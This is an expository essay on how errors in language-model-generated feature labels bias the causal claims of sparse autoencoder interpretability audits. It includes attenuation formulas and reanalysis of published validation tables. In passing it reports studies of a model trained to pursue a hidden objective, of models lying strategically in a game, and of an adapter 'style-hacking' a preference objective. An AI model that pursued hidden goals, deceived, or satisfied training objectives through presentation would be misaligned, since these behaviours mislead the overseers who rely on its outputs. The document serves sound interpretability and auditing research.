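# How errors in automated concept labels bias the causal claims of interpretability audits

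## What an audit by concept category claims, and where labels enter

Language models learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the rules they follow. An interpretability audit tries to recover some of those rules by examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers, because a model can give good answers for bad reasons. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret objective and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, two of them by inspecting the model's internal features.

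In one common form of audit, the auditor sorts thousands of a model's internal features into concept categories such as honesty or style, switches each category off, and reports which one a behaviour depended on. The result reads like a finding about concepts, for example that the model relies on style more than on honesty, but the experiment only tests lists of features that a person or program drew up.

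### From activations to a claim about honesty

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of a few thousand numbers, the activation. Single entries of this vector rarely mean anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few items from a much longer dictionary. For an activation $x$ it computes

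$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $f$ has many more entries than $x$, and $\hat{x}$ should come out close to $x$. Training also penalises large values in $f$, so on any given token nearly all of its entries are zero. Each entry is a feature. It corresponds to one direction in activation space (a column of $W_{dec}$), and it is active on few inputs.

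Researchers can change features as well as read them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to "forget" a word and replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget. When the researchers raised the activation of a feature for openness and honesty, the model gave an accurate answer. Ablation instead switches a feature off. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a careful version that encodes the activation, sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the rest, and adds back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen features change.

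Features have no names after training, only numbers. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. The answer, usually a short phrase, is the feature's explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as sometimes difficult, whether a person or a model reads the passages. The explanation can be wrong, or it can fit only the passages that activate the feature most strongly.

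Next a labeller, also a language model, reads the explanation and assigns a category label. The labeller usually has no access to the activations, so errors in the explanation carry over into the label, and the labeller can add its own. The auditor then ablates all features with the same label as a set. This removes any features the labeller wrongly included and leaves active any that it missed.

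The last step of the audit is to turn the measured change into a claim in the abstract. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes the correlational claim that a feature's direction matches a concept from the causal claim that intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the way its label implies. Only an intervention can test the causal claim. An audit by category has the great merit of intervening, but the meaning of "honesty" in its conclusion still comes from the explanations and the labels.

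In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying about one's role helps a player win. They then tuned more than 100 features automatically labelled as related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model kept lying whether they turned the features up or down, although tuning features labelled as being about bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. Either the autoencoder had not captured the mechanism behind strategic lying, or the deception labels were inaccurate. DeLeeuw and colleagues raise both possibilities, but their experiment cannot distinguish between them.

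### An audit of preference training

In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (September 2025, revised December 2025), Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues studied what a model learns from preference training, the stage at which developers tune it towards the answers people prefer. Ordinary preference training changes weights throughout the network, and the changes are hard to interpret. The researchers instead froze the model and trained a small adapter that can act only through the features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer. They used two of Google's open Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B below).

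At each token the adapter takes in the activation $x$ and puts out a steering vector $v$ with one entry per feature:

$$v = \mathrm{sign}(W_a x + b_a)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|W_a x + b_a| - \tau\big), \qquad x_{steered} = x + \mathrm{Decoder}(v).$$

A positive entry strengthens a feature and a negative one weakens it. The learned thresholds $\tau$ set small entries to zero, so the adapter leaves most features unchanged. On average, it steers 95 of roughly 65,000 features per token at 2B and 58 of roughly 16,000 at 9B.

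The training data, UltraFeedback, pair each prompt $p$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The adapter learns to lower the loss of a method called SimPO, averaged over these triplets:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w|p) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l|p) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives a response, $|y|$ is the response's length, $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The loss is low when the model assigns a clearly higher probability per token to the preferred response than to the rejected one. The adapter reduced the loss from 6.99 to 2.58 at 2B and from 6.09 to 2.46 at 9B. The purpose of the audit is to identify which features caused this reduction.

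The paper's categories are based on feature explanations from Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts them for many autoencoders. The explanations came without quality scores, which would have been too expensive to compute. DeepSeek V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, labelled each explanation by answering two separate yes-or-no questions, for about $20 in all. The alignment question covers ten kinds of feature. One is honesty and deception; others are morality, flattery, power-seeking, violence, refusals, and complex planning even where it is harmless. The style question, whose actual label is "formatting-related", covers features such as punctuation, capitals, spacing, lists, code layout, text length, and markers of tone. The experiments never ablated the honesty features on their own, so the paper's result about "concepts like honesty" is about the much wider alignment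 group.

The first step was to count the active features in each category. Compared with the autoencoder's ordinary activity, the adapter cut the share of alignment features among the active ones by about 44% at 2B and 54% at 9B, and raised the share of style features by about 155% and 256%. But a feature can be active without affecting the loss, so the second step was an ablation, which set the adapter's entries for one category to zero and recomputed the loss. This removes only the adapter's change to those features, which keep working in the frozen model.

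| Model | Switched off | Features in the set | Loss | Rise in loss per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | nothing | 0 | 2.58 | – |
| 2B | alignment | 11,143 | 2.63 | 4.49 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 2B | style | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2B | both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9B | nothing | 0 | 2.46 | – |
| 9B | alignment | 2,920 | 2.67 | 7.19 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9B | style | 1,889 | 3.21 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9B | both | 4,807 | 4.10 | 3.41 × 10⁻⁴ |

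The last column gives the effect per feature, which is the rise in loss divided by the size of the set. This effect is about 37 times larger for style than for alignment at 2B and about 5.5 times larger at 9B, whereas it would be the same in every row if every feature mattered equally. Ferrao and colleagues call this pattern "style-hacking", by which they mean that the adapter satisfies the preference objective largely through presentation. They support this interpretation by analysing its sensitivity to labelling errors and by retraining adapters that cannot use style features.

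The gap is large and in the same direction in both models, but some of the figures are imprecise. The alignment ablation at 2B raised the loss by 0.05. Because losses are given to two decimals, the true rise could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, which puts the ratio between about 31 and 46. The divisor for the effect per feature counts every feature in the category, although the adapter steers fewer than a hundred at a time and uses most of them rarely. The effect per feature is therefore an average over a set in which many features do almost nothing, and it depends on how many of these the labeller happened to include.

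The two categories account for only part of what the adapter does. Switching off every feature that DeepSeek V3 placed in either category undoes about 65% of the adapter's improvement over the frozen model at 2B, and about 45% at 9B.

### How good the labels were

To check the labeller, one author read a random sample of 300 explanations for each category and model and answered the same question as DeepSeek, without seeing its answers. The author's answers are the audit's reference labels. Each sampled explanation falls into one of four cells. A true positive (TP) is a feature that both the labeller and the author put in the category, and a true negative (TN) is one that both left out. A false positive (FP) is a feature that only the labeller put in, and a false negative (FN) is one that only the author put in.

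| Model and category | TP | TN | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 27 | 227 | 22 | 24 | 55% | 53% |
| 2B, style | 69 | 201 | 5 | 25 | 93% | 73% |
| 9B, alignment | 27 | 238 | 24 | 11 | 53% | 71% |
| 9B, style | 23 | 228 | 5 | 44 | 82% | 34% |

Precision is the share of the labeller's picks that belong in the category, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of what belongs there that the labeller picked, TP / (TP + FN). The paper reports a correlation coefficient and accuracy, which is the share of all 300 features on which the two agree. Accuracy runs from 84% to 90%, partly because most features belong to neither category and are easy to leave out. DeepSeek V3 scored 85% on the 2B sample, where a labeller that never answered "alignment" would have scored 83%.

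An ablated set with low precision includes features from outside the category, while one with low recall misses features that belong to it. The 2B alignment set has a precision of 55% by the author's own reading, so about 5,000 of its 11,143 features do not belong there. The 9B style set has fairly high precision but low recall. In the sample, the person labeled 67 features as style and DeepSeek labeled 28, but they agreed on only 23. Scaled up to the whole autoencoder, this means the ablated set misses around 2,400 style features (give or take about 650, given the sample size), more than the 1,889 it contains. Some of the improvement that survived both ablations at 9B may well come from style features that were labeled as something else.

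The check covers only the step from explanation to category, because the author, like DeepSeek, read the explanations and not the passages on which the features were active. If an explanation is wrong, the author and DeepSeek will tend to put the feature in the same wrong category, and the table counts that as agreement. For example, the explanation for feature 10827 at 2B is "Legal terminology", a subject area, which the style question expressly excludes. Yet the feature is among those the adapter strengthens most, on prompts about Broadway actors and 1920s music, and Ferrao and colleagues treat it as part of a "formatting mask" that the adapter applies to every answer. Either the explanation misses what this feature does or Ferrao and colleagues misread its role, and rereading the explanation won't settle which.

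Only one person coded the sample, so it also cannot show how closely two people would have agreed. The authors call the agreement "reliable" in their main text, but in their limitations section they write that "our causal claims are mediated by an LLM-based classifier with moderate human agreement". "Moderate" seems the better description, at least for three of the four rows.

### Ablating a set, or measuring features one by one

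Other studies depend on labelled sets in much the same way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which features of a model best predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the features into semantic, syntactic, lexical, predictive and other, and two graduate students checked 100 per category in each layer. They moved 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic to other categories. Guo and colleagues then ablated each category and recorded the fall in explained variance, which was 0.14 for semantic features, 0.02 for syntactic ones and 0.05 for a random set as large as the semantic one. Elsewhere the paper reports that the full model explains only 0.092 of the variance, which is less than the fall for semantic features, so the ranking is safer to rely on than the sizes. Removing thousands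 of features does damage regardless of what they represent, and the random set shows how much. Ferrao and colleagues instead divide the damage by the number of features removed, which assumes that damage grows in proportion to that number.

The alternative is to ablate each feature alone. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, using features that respond to a single word and its variants. After each ablation, they recorded the change in the score the model gives that word, then averaged the changes for 26,594 features by semantic category. The average change was −0.522 for number features, −0.220 for function words such as "the", and −0.063 for ordinary nouns.

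Written out for the case of style and alignment, the set design yields one number per category $C$,

$$\bar{\Delta}_C = \frac{\mathcal{L}(C \text{ off}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{all on})}{|C|},$$

while the feature-by-feature design yields an effect $\delta_i = \mathcal{L}(i \text{ off}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{all on})$ for every feature $i$, which the auditor can regress on its label:

$$\delta_i = a + b\,s_i + e_i.$$

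Here $s_i$ is 1 for a feature labelled style and 0 for one labelled alignment, $e_i$ is what the label leaves unexplained, and $b$ is the difference between the two categories' average effects.

Ablation effects do not simply add up, so $\bar{\Delta}_C$ need not equal the average of $\delta_i$ over the set, and the choice of design affects more than the compute required. In the 9B audit, ablating alignment raised the loss by 0.21 and ablating style raised it by 0.75, for a sum of 0.96, but ablating both together raised it by 1.64. Features can substitute for one another, so that removing one does little and removing the group does a lot. Cho and colleagues saw this directly in one family of autoencoders, where a word kept roughly its old rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time after they deleted its feature. Set ablation captures the combined effect of such features, which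 single ablations largely miss. This is an argument for the set design, which also requires far fewer ablations (three per model for Ferrao and colleagues, against more than 26,000 at 2B to cover the same features singly).

Labelling errors, however, affect the two designs at different points. With single ablations, the labels play no part in the experiment, so each $\delta_i$ is a sound measurement even if the feature is mislabelled. The label enters afterwards as a misclassified regressor, an explanatory variable that is wrong for some units. An auditor who corrects some labels can quickly recompute $b$ and check whether the mislabelled features have unusual effects.

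Something similar holds for Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who ablate nothing but regress people's choices between two responses on autoencoder features of the responses. A language model describes each feature, and a poor description leaves the coefficient as it was while attaching it to the wrong concept. (They add that they cannot be sure the features cause the choices.)

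In a set ablation, the auditor uses the labels to choose which features to switch off, so a wrong label changes the experiment. The result is a single total for thousands of features, and it doesn't show which of them produced the effect. A reader who doubts some of the labels in the 9B style set cannot simply move those features to another category and redo the division, because someone has to run the ablation again with a different list.

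## How much wrong labels can bias the result

In the simplest case, an auditor compares features in a category with features outside it, and the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to how much a feature matters. The auditor can then calculate the exact bias from a validation table like the one Ferrao and colleagues published. The bias can be larger, and in either direction, when there are more than two categories or when the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern.

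### Two groups and random error

Suppose the auditor has ablated every feature, one at a time. Let $\mu_1$ be the average effect of the features that truly belong to the category and $\mu_0$ the average effect of the rest. The auditor wants to know $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ but has only the labels, so the auditor compares the features that the labeller put in the category with those it left out.

Each of these labelled groups is a mixture. The share of right members is the precision $P$ in the group with the label. In the group without it, this share is the negative predictive value $N$, which is TN / (TN + FN). Now assume that the errors are random: among features that truly belong to the category, those the labeller missed have the same average effect as those it caught, and likewise for the features outside. The averages of the two labelled groups are then

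$$\text{with the label: } P\mu_1 + (1-P)\mu_0, \qquad \text{without it: } (1-N)\mu_1 + N\mu_0.$$

Subtracting the second from the first and collecting terms gives

$$\text{labelled difference} = (P + N - 1)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The term $P + N - 1$ is the attenuation factor, the fraction of the true difference that remains after labelling. The result goes back to Aigner's *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (1973). The form used here follows Farahat's *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which subtracts the share of wrong members in each group from one.

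With perfect labels the factor is 1. If the labeller tossed a coin for each feature, $P$ would equal the category's share of all features and $N$ would equal the share outside it, so they would add up to 1 and the factor would be 0. The factor is negative only if the labeller does worse than chance. On average, random labelling errors between two groups therefore shrink the difference between them and never enlarge it.

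In the 2B model, the alignment labels have a precision of 0.551 and a negative predictive value of 0.904. If alignment features had a true effect of 10 and all other features an effect of 0, the labelled alignment group would average 5.51 and the rest 0.96. The auditor would report a difference of 4.55, which is 46% of the true one. The same calculation for all four rows of the validation table gives the following:

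| Labels | Accuracy | Precision | Negative predictive value | Attenuation factor | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 85% | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.31–0.60 |
| 2B, style | 90% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75–0.89 |
| 9B, alignment | 88% | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.35–0.62 |
| 9B, style | 84% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.51–0.81 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how much of the true difference the labels preserve. At 9B, the alignment labels are more accurate than the style labels but preserve less of it. The ranges in the last column reflect only the uncertainty from sample size. At 2B, only 49 of the 300 sampled explanations were labelled alignment, so the factor of 0.46 could easily be 0.31 or 0.60. To undo the attenuation, an auditor would have to multiply the labelled difference by 1.7 to 3.2.

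The attenuation factor also depends on how common the category is, so a labeller that works tolerably on a broad category can be nearly useless on a narrow one. At 2B, alignment features made up 17% of the sample, and the labeller caught 53% of them and wrongly included 9% of the other features. If a category held only 2% of features, as honesty alone might, a labeller with the same error rates would mostly pick features from outside the category. Its precision would fall to 11% and the attenuation factor to 0.10.

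Outside interpretability, too, a classifier with a low overall error rate can be wrong about much of a small group. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) studied job advertisements that a classifier had sorted into remote and other work. According to Farahat, for a later version of the paper they drew 1,000 advertisements at random and read the 26 that the classifier had marked as remote. Nine of them were not remote, which is an error rate below 1% across the 1,000 advertisements but makes about a third of the "remote" group wrong.

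The two-group result does not hold in every audit, so an auditor who finds a large difference cannot always conclude that the true one is larger still. Epidemiologists have long used this inference as a rule of thumb for random errors in recording who was exposed to what (they call such errors "nondifferential"), and they have also documented exceptions. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) point out that in any single study, random errors can by chance fall unevenly between the groups and push the estimate either way. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples showing that bias towards zero is not guaranteed when errors are only approximately random.

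This kind of chance can affect even an audit of thousands of features. The adapter that Ferrao and colleagues trained steers a few features orders of magnitude more often than the rest, and putting one of those few in the wrong category could shift an average more than hundreds of mistakes about features the adapter rarely steers.

### Three categories

The audit's main result compares style features with alignment features, but most features are in a third group, "other". The bias from wrongly included features therefore depends on which group they come from.

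Take an invented case in which the true effect per feature is 10 for style, 2 for honesty and 0 for everything else. The labeller's honesty set is 55% correct, about the precision of the real alignment labels. If the remaining 45% are all "other" features, the set averages 0.55 × 2 = 1.1. If style features make up 10% of the set, they add 0.10 × 10 and the average is 2.1. At 25% style it is 3.6. Assuming for simplicity that the style set contains only style features, the auditor would report:

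| Style features in the honesty set | Average of the honesty set | Style minus honesty | Style divided by honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth (perfect labels) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 0% | 1.1 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

Precision is 55% in each of the last three rows, and the labeller's mistakes are random within each true category, but the estimated honesty average is about half its true value in one row and nearly double in another. In the 0% row, random error exaggerates the difference between style and honesty, which cannot happen with only two groups. In the 10% row, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel, so the auditor's estimate is nearly correct even though almost half the set is mislabelled.

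The general condition is short. Write $s$, $h$ and $o$ for the true effects of style, honesty and other features, $P$ for the precision of the honesty set and $c$ for the share of that set that is really style. The set then averages $Ph + cs + (1-P-c)\,o$, and this exceeds the true value $h$ when

$$\frac{c}{1-P} > \frac{h-o}{s-o},$$

provided that style features have larger effects than other features. The left side is the fraction of the wrongly included features that are style. The right side is honesty's effect as a fraction of style's, both measured from the level of "other". In the example it is 2/10, so the honesty average comes out too high as soon as more than one in five of the mistakes are style features. The weaker the effect of honesty really is, the fewer stray style features it takes to exaggerate it.

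Wrong labels can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose the adapter's changes to honesty features worked slightly against the training objective, with a true effect of −1. If only 55% of the features labeled "honesty" were correctly labeled and 10% were style features, the average effect for the set would be +0.45, and the auditor would report that honesty features help.

*Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) constructs epidemiological examples with several levels of exposure to a hazard and purely random errors in assigning people to a level. These errors can exaggerate the estimated effect of an intermediate level or reverse its direction. In two examples the whole trend reverses, so that more exposure appears to mean less disease.

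The bias also depends on which sets an auditor compares. *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* describes a case with three levels in which the errors only swap levels 2 and 3. Comparisons of either level with level 1 can then be biased in either direction, but the difference between levels 2 and 3 shrinks, unless the errors are so bad that a wrong label is likelier than a right one. Suppose one in ten features in the honesty set is really a style feature, one in ten in the style set is really an honesty feature, and there are no other mistakes. The honesty set's average then rises from 2 to 2.8, and the style set's falls from 10 to 9.2. Honesty looks too strong compared with "other" and style too weak, while the gap between them falls from 8 to 6.4. If a labeller confuses only style with honesty, and is right more often than wrong, an auditor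 can therefore trust the direction of the difference between the two sets. That direction can be wrong if "other" features are also mislabelled and dilute the two sets unequally.

This is still standard advice among epidemiologists. Cooper, Powers and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, list errors among several exposure categories as one of the exceptions to the rule that random error biases results towards no effect. They also describe a study of silica dust and lupus. When the researchers inferred exposure from standard industry and occupation codes, exposed people seemed to have 0.4 times the usual risk of lupus, so an analyst with only the codes would have concluded that silica protects against it. When they used detailed job histories, the estimate was 2.9 times the usual risk. Nobody has shown that the errors in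 the codes were random, so the study doesn't directly test the 1990 result.

The published validation of the style and alignment labels does not show which row of the invented table the real audit resembles. The author's yes-or-no answers show that 22 of the 49 features labelled as alignment in the 2B sample were mislabelled, but not how many of those 22 were style features. To find out, a coder has to assign every sampled feature to one of the three groups, which gives a three-by-three table of automated labels against the coder's labels.

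Ferrao and colleagues consider confusion between their two categories. They argue that the style labels are precise, so the style set can contain few alignment features. The alignment set could contain many more mislabeled style features, and moving those to the style set would lower the alignment average and widen the gap. This is right for style features, but "other" features in the alignment set bias the gap in the opposite direction, because they lower the alignment average and exaggerate the gap. The researchers treat that possibility separately, as their worst case. Both effects can occur at once, and their relative size depends on the number missing from the validation table.

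### When the auditor ablates a whole set

If effects were additive, a set ablation would give an effect per feature of $P\mu_1 + (1-P)\mu_0$, the average effect of the features with the label. This average does not depend on the negative predictive value, because there is no second group to subtract.

False positives that have little effect dilute this average. Features that the labeller missed never enter it, so random misses lower the measured total but don't shift the average. Precision therefore determines how far off the effect per feature is, and recall determines how much of the category's total effect the ablation captures. For the 9B style set, precision is 82% and recall is 34%. If effects added up and the false positives did nothing, the effect per feature would be about 18% too low, and the ablation would have captured only about a third of the total effect of style features.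 The measured rise in loss of 0.75 would then correspond to a true total of about 2.2. Misses are thus the main concern when estimating how much the adapter depends on style overall, while false positives are the first concern when comparing style with alignment as a ratio.

This division assumes that the features' effects add up, and in this audit they do not. At 2B, switching off the alignment features raises the loss by 0.05 when the adapter's style features are on, and by 0.33 when they are already off. At 9B the two figures are 0.21 and 0.89. The alignment features and their labels are the same in both measurements, and only the state of the style features changes, so the formula has no fixed effect per alignment feature to average.

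Random misses by the labeller don't bias the average effect per feature when effects add up, but when features interact, a miss can erase the effect or double it. Suppose two features can stand in for each other, so the loss rises by 1 only when both are switched off. If the labeller catches both, the auditor measures an effect of 0.5 per feature. If it misses one, that feature stays on, the loss doesn't change, and the auditor reports zero. If the two features instead work only in combination, switching off either one raises the loss by the full 1. The auditor still measures 0.5 per feature when both are labelled, but measures 1 when the labeller misses one.

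The real adapter looks more like the first pair, because at both model sizes switching off one category does more damage when the other is already off. If features within a category interact the same way, the many style features that the labeller missed at 9B partly made up for those the auditor switched off, and the measured effect of style is too low. This is a guess, because the published ablations show interaction only between categories. Part of the extra damage may also come from the loss function. It is nearly flat for pairs of responses that the model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and becomes steep once the model starts to rank them wrongly.

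An auditor can therefore compute an attenuation factor from the validation table, but the factor strictly applies only to averages of single-feature effects. For a set ablation, it roughly indicates how inaccurate the labels are.

### Errors related to the effect

So far we have assumed that the labeller's mistakes are random within each true category. Error is selective when they are not, for example when the features the labeller misses have larger effects than those it catches. We can't detect selective error from precision and recall, because neither depends on which features are mislabelled.

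The clearest measured case is Farahat's study of pay for remote work, in which a small language model, Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters, read 35,618 LinkedIn job postings and marked those offering fully remote work. Among postings similar in industry, experience level and contract type, the jobs marked remote paid 0.086 log points more than the rest, or about 9%. After checking 650 postings by hand and correcting for the model's labelling errors, Farahat estimated the gap at 0.14 log points, or about 15%.

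These labels would have passed the usual quality check, since about 95% of the postings that the model marked as remote were remote according to their own text. But the model missed 55% of the 4,787 postings whose employers had ticked a box for remote work. It caught short postings that announced remote work at the top and tended to miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long postings are typically for better-paid jobs, so among comparable remote postings, the missed ones paid 8 log points more than the caught ones. The misses therefore distorted both groups, by removing well-paid jobs from the remote group and adding them to the comparison group.

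Because the employers' box exists for every posting, Farahat could treat it as the truth and repair one kind of error at a time:

| Labels used | Estimated pay gap |
|---|---|
| employers' own box | 0.150 |
| language model | 0.086 |
| language model, false positives removed | 0.077 |
| language model, misses removed | 0.153 |
| language model, same number of misses but chosen at random | 0.128 |

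Removing the misses eliminates the bias, but removing the false positives does not reduce it. The last row shows that the estimate would have been 0.128 if the same number of misses had been spread at random over the remote postings. So about two thirds of the bias comes from which postings the model missed, rather than how many.

The 95% interval for the hand-checked figure runs from about 0.08 to 0.19. This includes the uncorrected 0.086, so the 650 checks alone do not prove that the model's labels gave a wrong answer. The employers' box is stronger evidence because it covers all the postings, but it also has errors. Of the postings that the model marked as remote and the employer did not, 86% turned out to be remote when someone read them.

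Farahat extends the two-group formula to cover such errors. In the notation used above, with $\Delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ for the true difference,

$$\text{labelled difference} = (P+N-1)\,\Delta + \kappa_1 d_1 + \kappa_0 d_0.$$

Here $d_1$ is the average effect of the category's members that the labeller caught, minus the average effect of those it missed. The other gap, $d_0$, is the average effect of the false positives minus that of the features rightly left out. Random error means that both are zero. The weights are

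$$\kappa_1 = Pm + (1-N)(1-m), \qquad \kappa_0 = (1-P)(1-a) + Na,$$

where $m$ is the share of the category that the labeller missed (one minus recall) and $a$ is the share of outside features that it wrongly included. When most labels in both groups are right, $\kappa_1$ is close to $m$. So a labeller that misses half the category passes on about half of any difference between caught and missed members, however rare the category is.

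In the tenth of the postings where remote work was rarest, the true pay gap was 0.42. Attenuation alone would have reduced the estimate to 0.25. The selective misses lowered it to 0.11, and the false positives, which paid better than ordinary on-site jobs, raised it to 0.14. An analyst who tried to correct the error by dividing 0.14 by the attenuation factor would have got about 0.23, far below the true gap.

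The 9B style labels illustrate how selective misses could bias an audit. Their attenuation factor is 0.66 and the weight $\kappa_1$ is about 0.6. If the style features that the labeller missed have larger effects than those it caught, by half of the true difference between style and the rest, the labelled difference would be 0.36 of the true one. If the missed features are weaker by the same amount, it would be 0.96. Both cases fit the published validation table equally well, so the table can't show whether the labels hide about two thirds of the difference or almost none of it. Nobody has measured which case applies here, but selective error is plausible if, for example, features with wide influence are harder to describe in a short phrase.

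The same reasoning applies to the three-category example. If the auditor merges style and "other" into one group outside honesty, errors that were random among the three categories become selective. The false positives come mostly from style, so their effects are unusually large for the merged group, and $d_0$ is positive.

Whether misses or false positives deserve more attention also depends on how selective the errors are. Farahat calculates that when a category holds 3% of units and a labeller misses half of its members, random misses account for half the bias only if they outnumber false positives by about 33 to 1. If the missed members' outcomes are higher than those of the caught members by half the true difference, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 is enough. An auditor doing a precision check reads only the features with the label, and so finds false positives but no misses.

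A regression with control variables adds a smaller distortion. When the effect differs between units, such a regression gives most weight to the effect in the smaller group. Remote jobs were 13% of the postings, but the effect among them received 81% of the weight. The labels made the remote group look half its actual size and raised that weight to 92%, so the regression relied more on the effect that the labels had biased. This added weight accounts for about a fifth of the bias in the pay gap. The same distortion would matter to an auditor who regresses single-feature effects on category while controlling for, say, how often each feature is active.

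Selective errors can inflate an estimate as well as shrink it. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) simulated regressions on machine-predicted variables and got estimates close to half the true value in some designs and well above it in others. It also reanalysed a study that had found, across more than half a million speeches in the German parliament, that those with language typical of women drew fewer reactions. Correcting for error in the language measure made most of the estimated effects 50 to 100% larger. The correction relies on separately trained measures having independent errors, so it would not remove an error they all share.

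### Why more data does not help

An auditor can label another ten thousand features for a few dollars, which reduces sampling error but not labelling bias. The bias depends on the proportions $P$ and $N$ and on which features the labeller gets wrong, and using the same labeller on more explanations doesn't change any of these.

Battaglia and colleagues worked out how random label errors affect confidence intervals by comparing a regression on machine-generated labels with the same regression on the true labels. As the sample grows and the labels improve with it, the spread of the estimates approaches what true labels would give, and the ordinary standard errors are correct. But the estimates centre on the wrong value, and so do the confidence intervals. More cautious standard errors would widen the intervals without removing this bias.

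Their result also shows how good the labels have to be. For yes-or-no labels, the bias relative to the width of the interval grows with

$$\sqrt{n} \times (\text{false positives as a share of all units}),$$

where $n$ is the number of units. With a hundred times as many features, a labeller would have to make a tenth as many false positives per feature just to keep the interval as reliable as before. When Battaglia and colleagues applied their correction to wages and remote work in different occupations, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected intervals, although the classifier was highly accurate and had learned from thousands of human labels.

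Farahat gives a formula for how often a nominal 95% interval contains the truth. If the bias is $r$ standard errors, the probability is

$$\Phi(1.96 - r) - \Phi(-1.96 - r),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A bias of one standard error lowers the coverage from 95% to 83%, which a researcher might put up with. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error, so the same bias is now two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%. After another quadrupling it is 2%.

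The job postings follow this pattern. Farahat drew samples of various sizes from the data, again treating the employers' box as the truth, and checked whether the interval from the model's labels contained the true pay gap. It did in less than 10% of samples at 10,000 postings, and in none of 200 samples at the full 35,618. A better set of labels, which also counted a posting as remote if its location was just "United States", caught 72% of remote jobs, up from 45%, but its interval contained the true gap only 16% of the time at full size.

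An audit's sample size could mean the number of prompts, features or checked labels. Running the ablation on more prompts measures the loss more precisely, but the list of ablated features still includes the mislabelled ones. A larger autoencoder adds data points to a regression on single-feature effects and narrows the interval, but the estimate is just as wrong if the labeller is no better. In the audit by Ferrao and colleagues, the labeller sorted about 65,000 features for the 2B model, but its errors in each category are known only from 300 of them.

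## How explanations of features go wrong

The human check of DeepSeek V3's labels could not catch errors in the explanations themselves, because the coder read the same texts. The effect of such errors on the arithmetic is easy to work out. Imagine that a careful reader classifies every explanation. Let $P_e$ be the share of features with a style explanation that really are style features, and $N_e$ the share of features with any other explanation that really are not. Let $P$ and $N$ be the precision and negative predictive value of the labeller, judged against the careful reader. If the errors at both steps are random, and the labeller has no information about a feature beyond how its explanation reads, then

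$$\text{labelled difference} = (P_e + N_e - 1)\,(P + N - 1)\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The validation table gives only the second factor, which is 0.82 for the 2B style labels. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of the style explanations and 90% of the others were right about the category. The first factor would then be 0.70, and 57% of the true difference would remain instead of 82%, but the published table would be the same.

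### From activating passages to a phrase

Having a second language model, the explainer, summarise activating passages goes back to Bills and colleagues (2023), who did this for single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. Many pipelines show the explainer only the passages with the strongest activations, but some also sample weaker ones, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

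Researchers score explanations in several ways. In simulation, a model reads the explanation and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Detection takes less compute, because the model only has to predict whether a passage activates the feature at all. In fuzzing, it has to predict whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. All three test whether an explanation predicts the feature's activity, and none involves changing the feature.

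Some features may have no phrase that describes them well. Paulo and Belrose tested whether people could see a pattern in a feature's passages without an explanation. Participants read five short passages, four of which activated the feature, and had to pick the one that didn't. Over 105 features of a small model, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With passages from the strongest tenth of activations, they reached 78%. But they scored below 30% on one feature in seven, and an explainer that has to summarise such passages will usually produce a phrase anyway.

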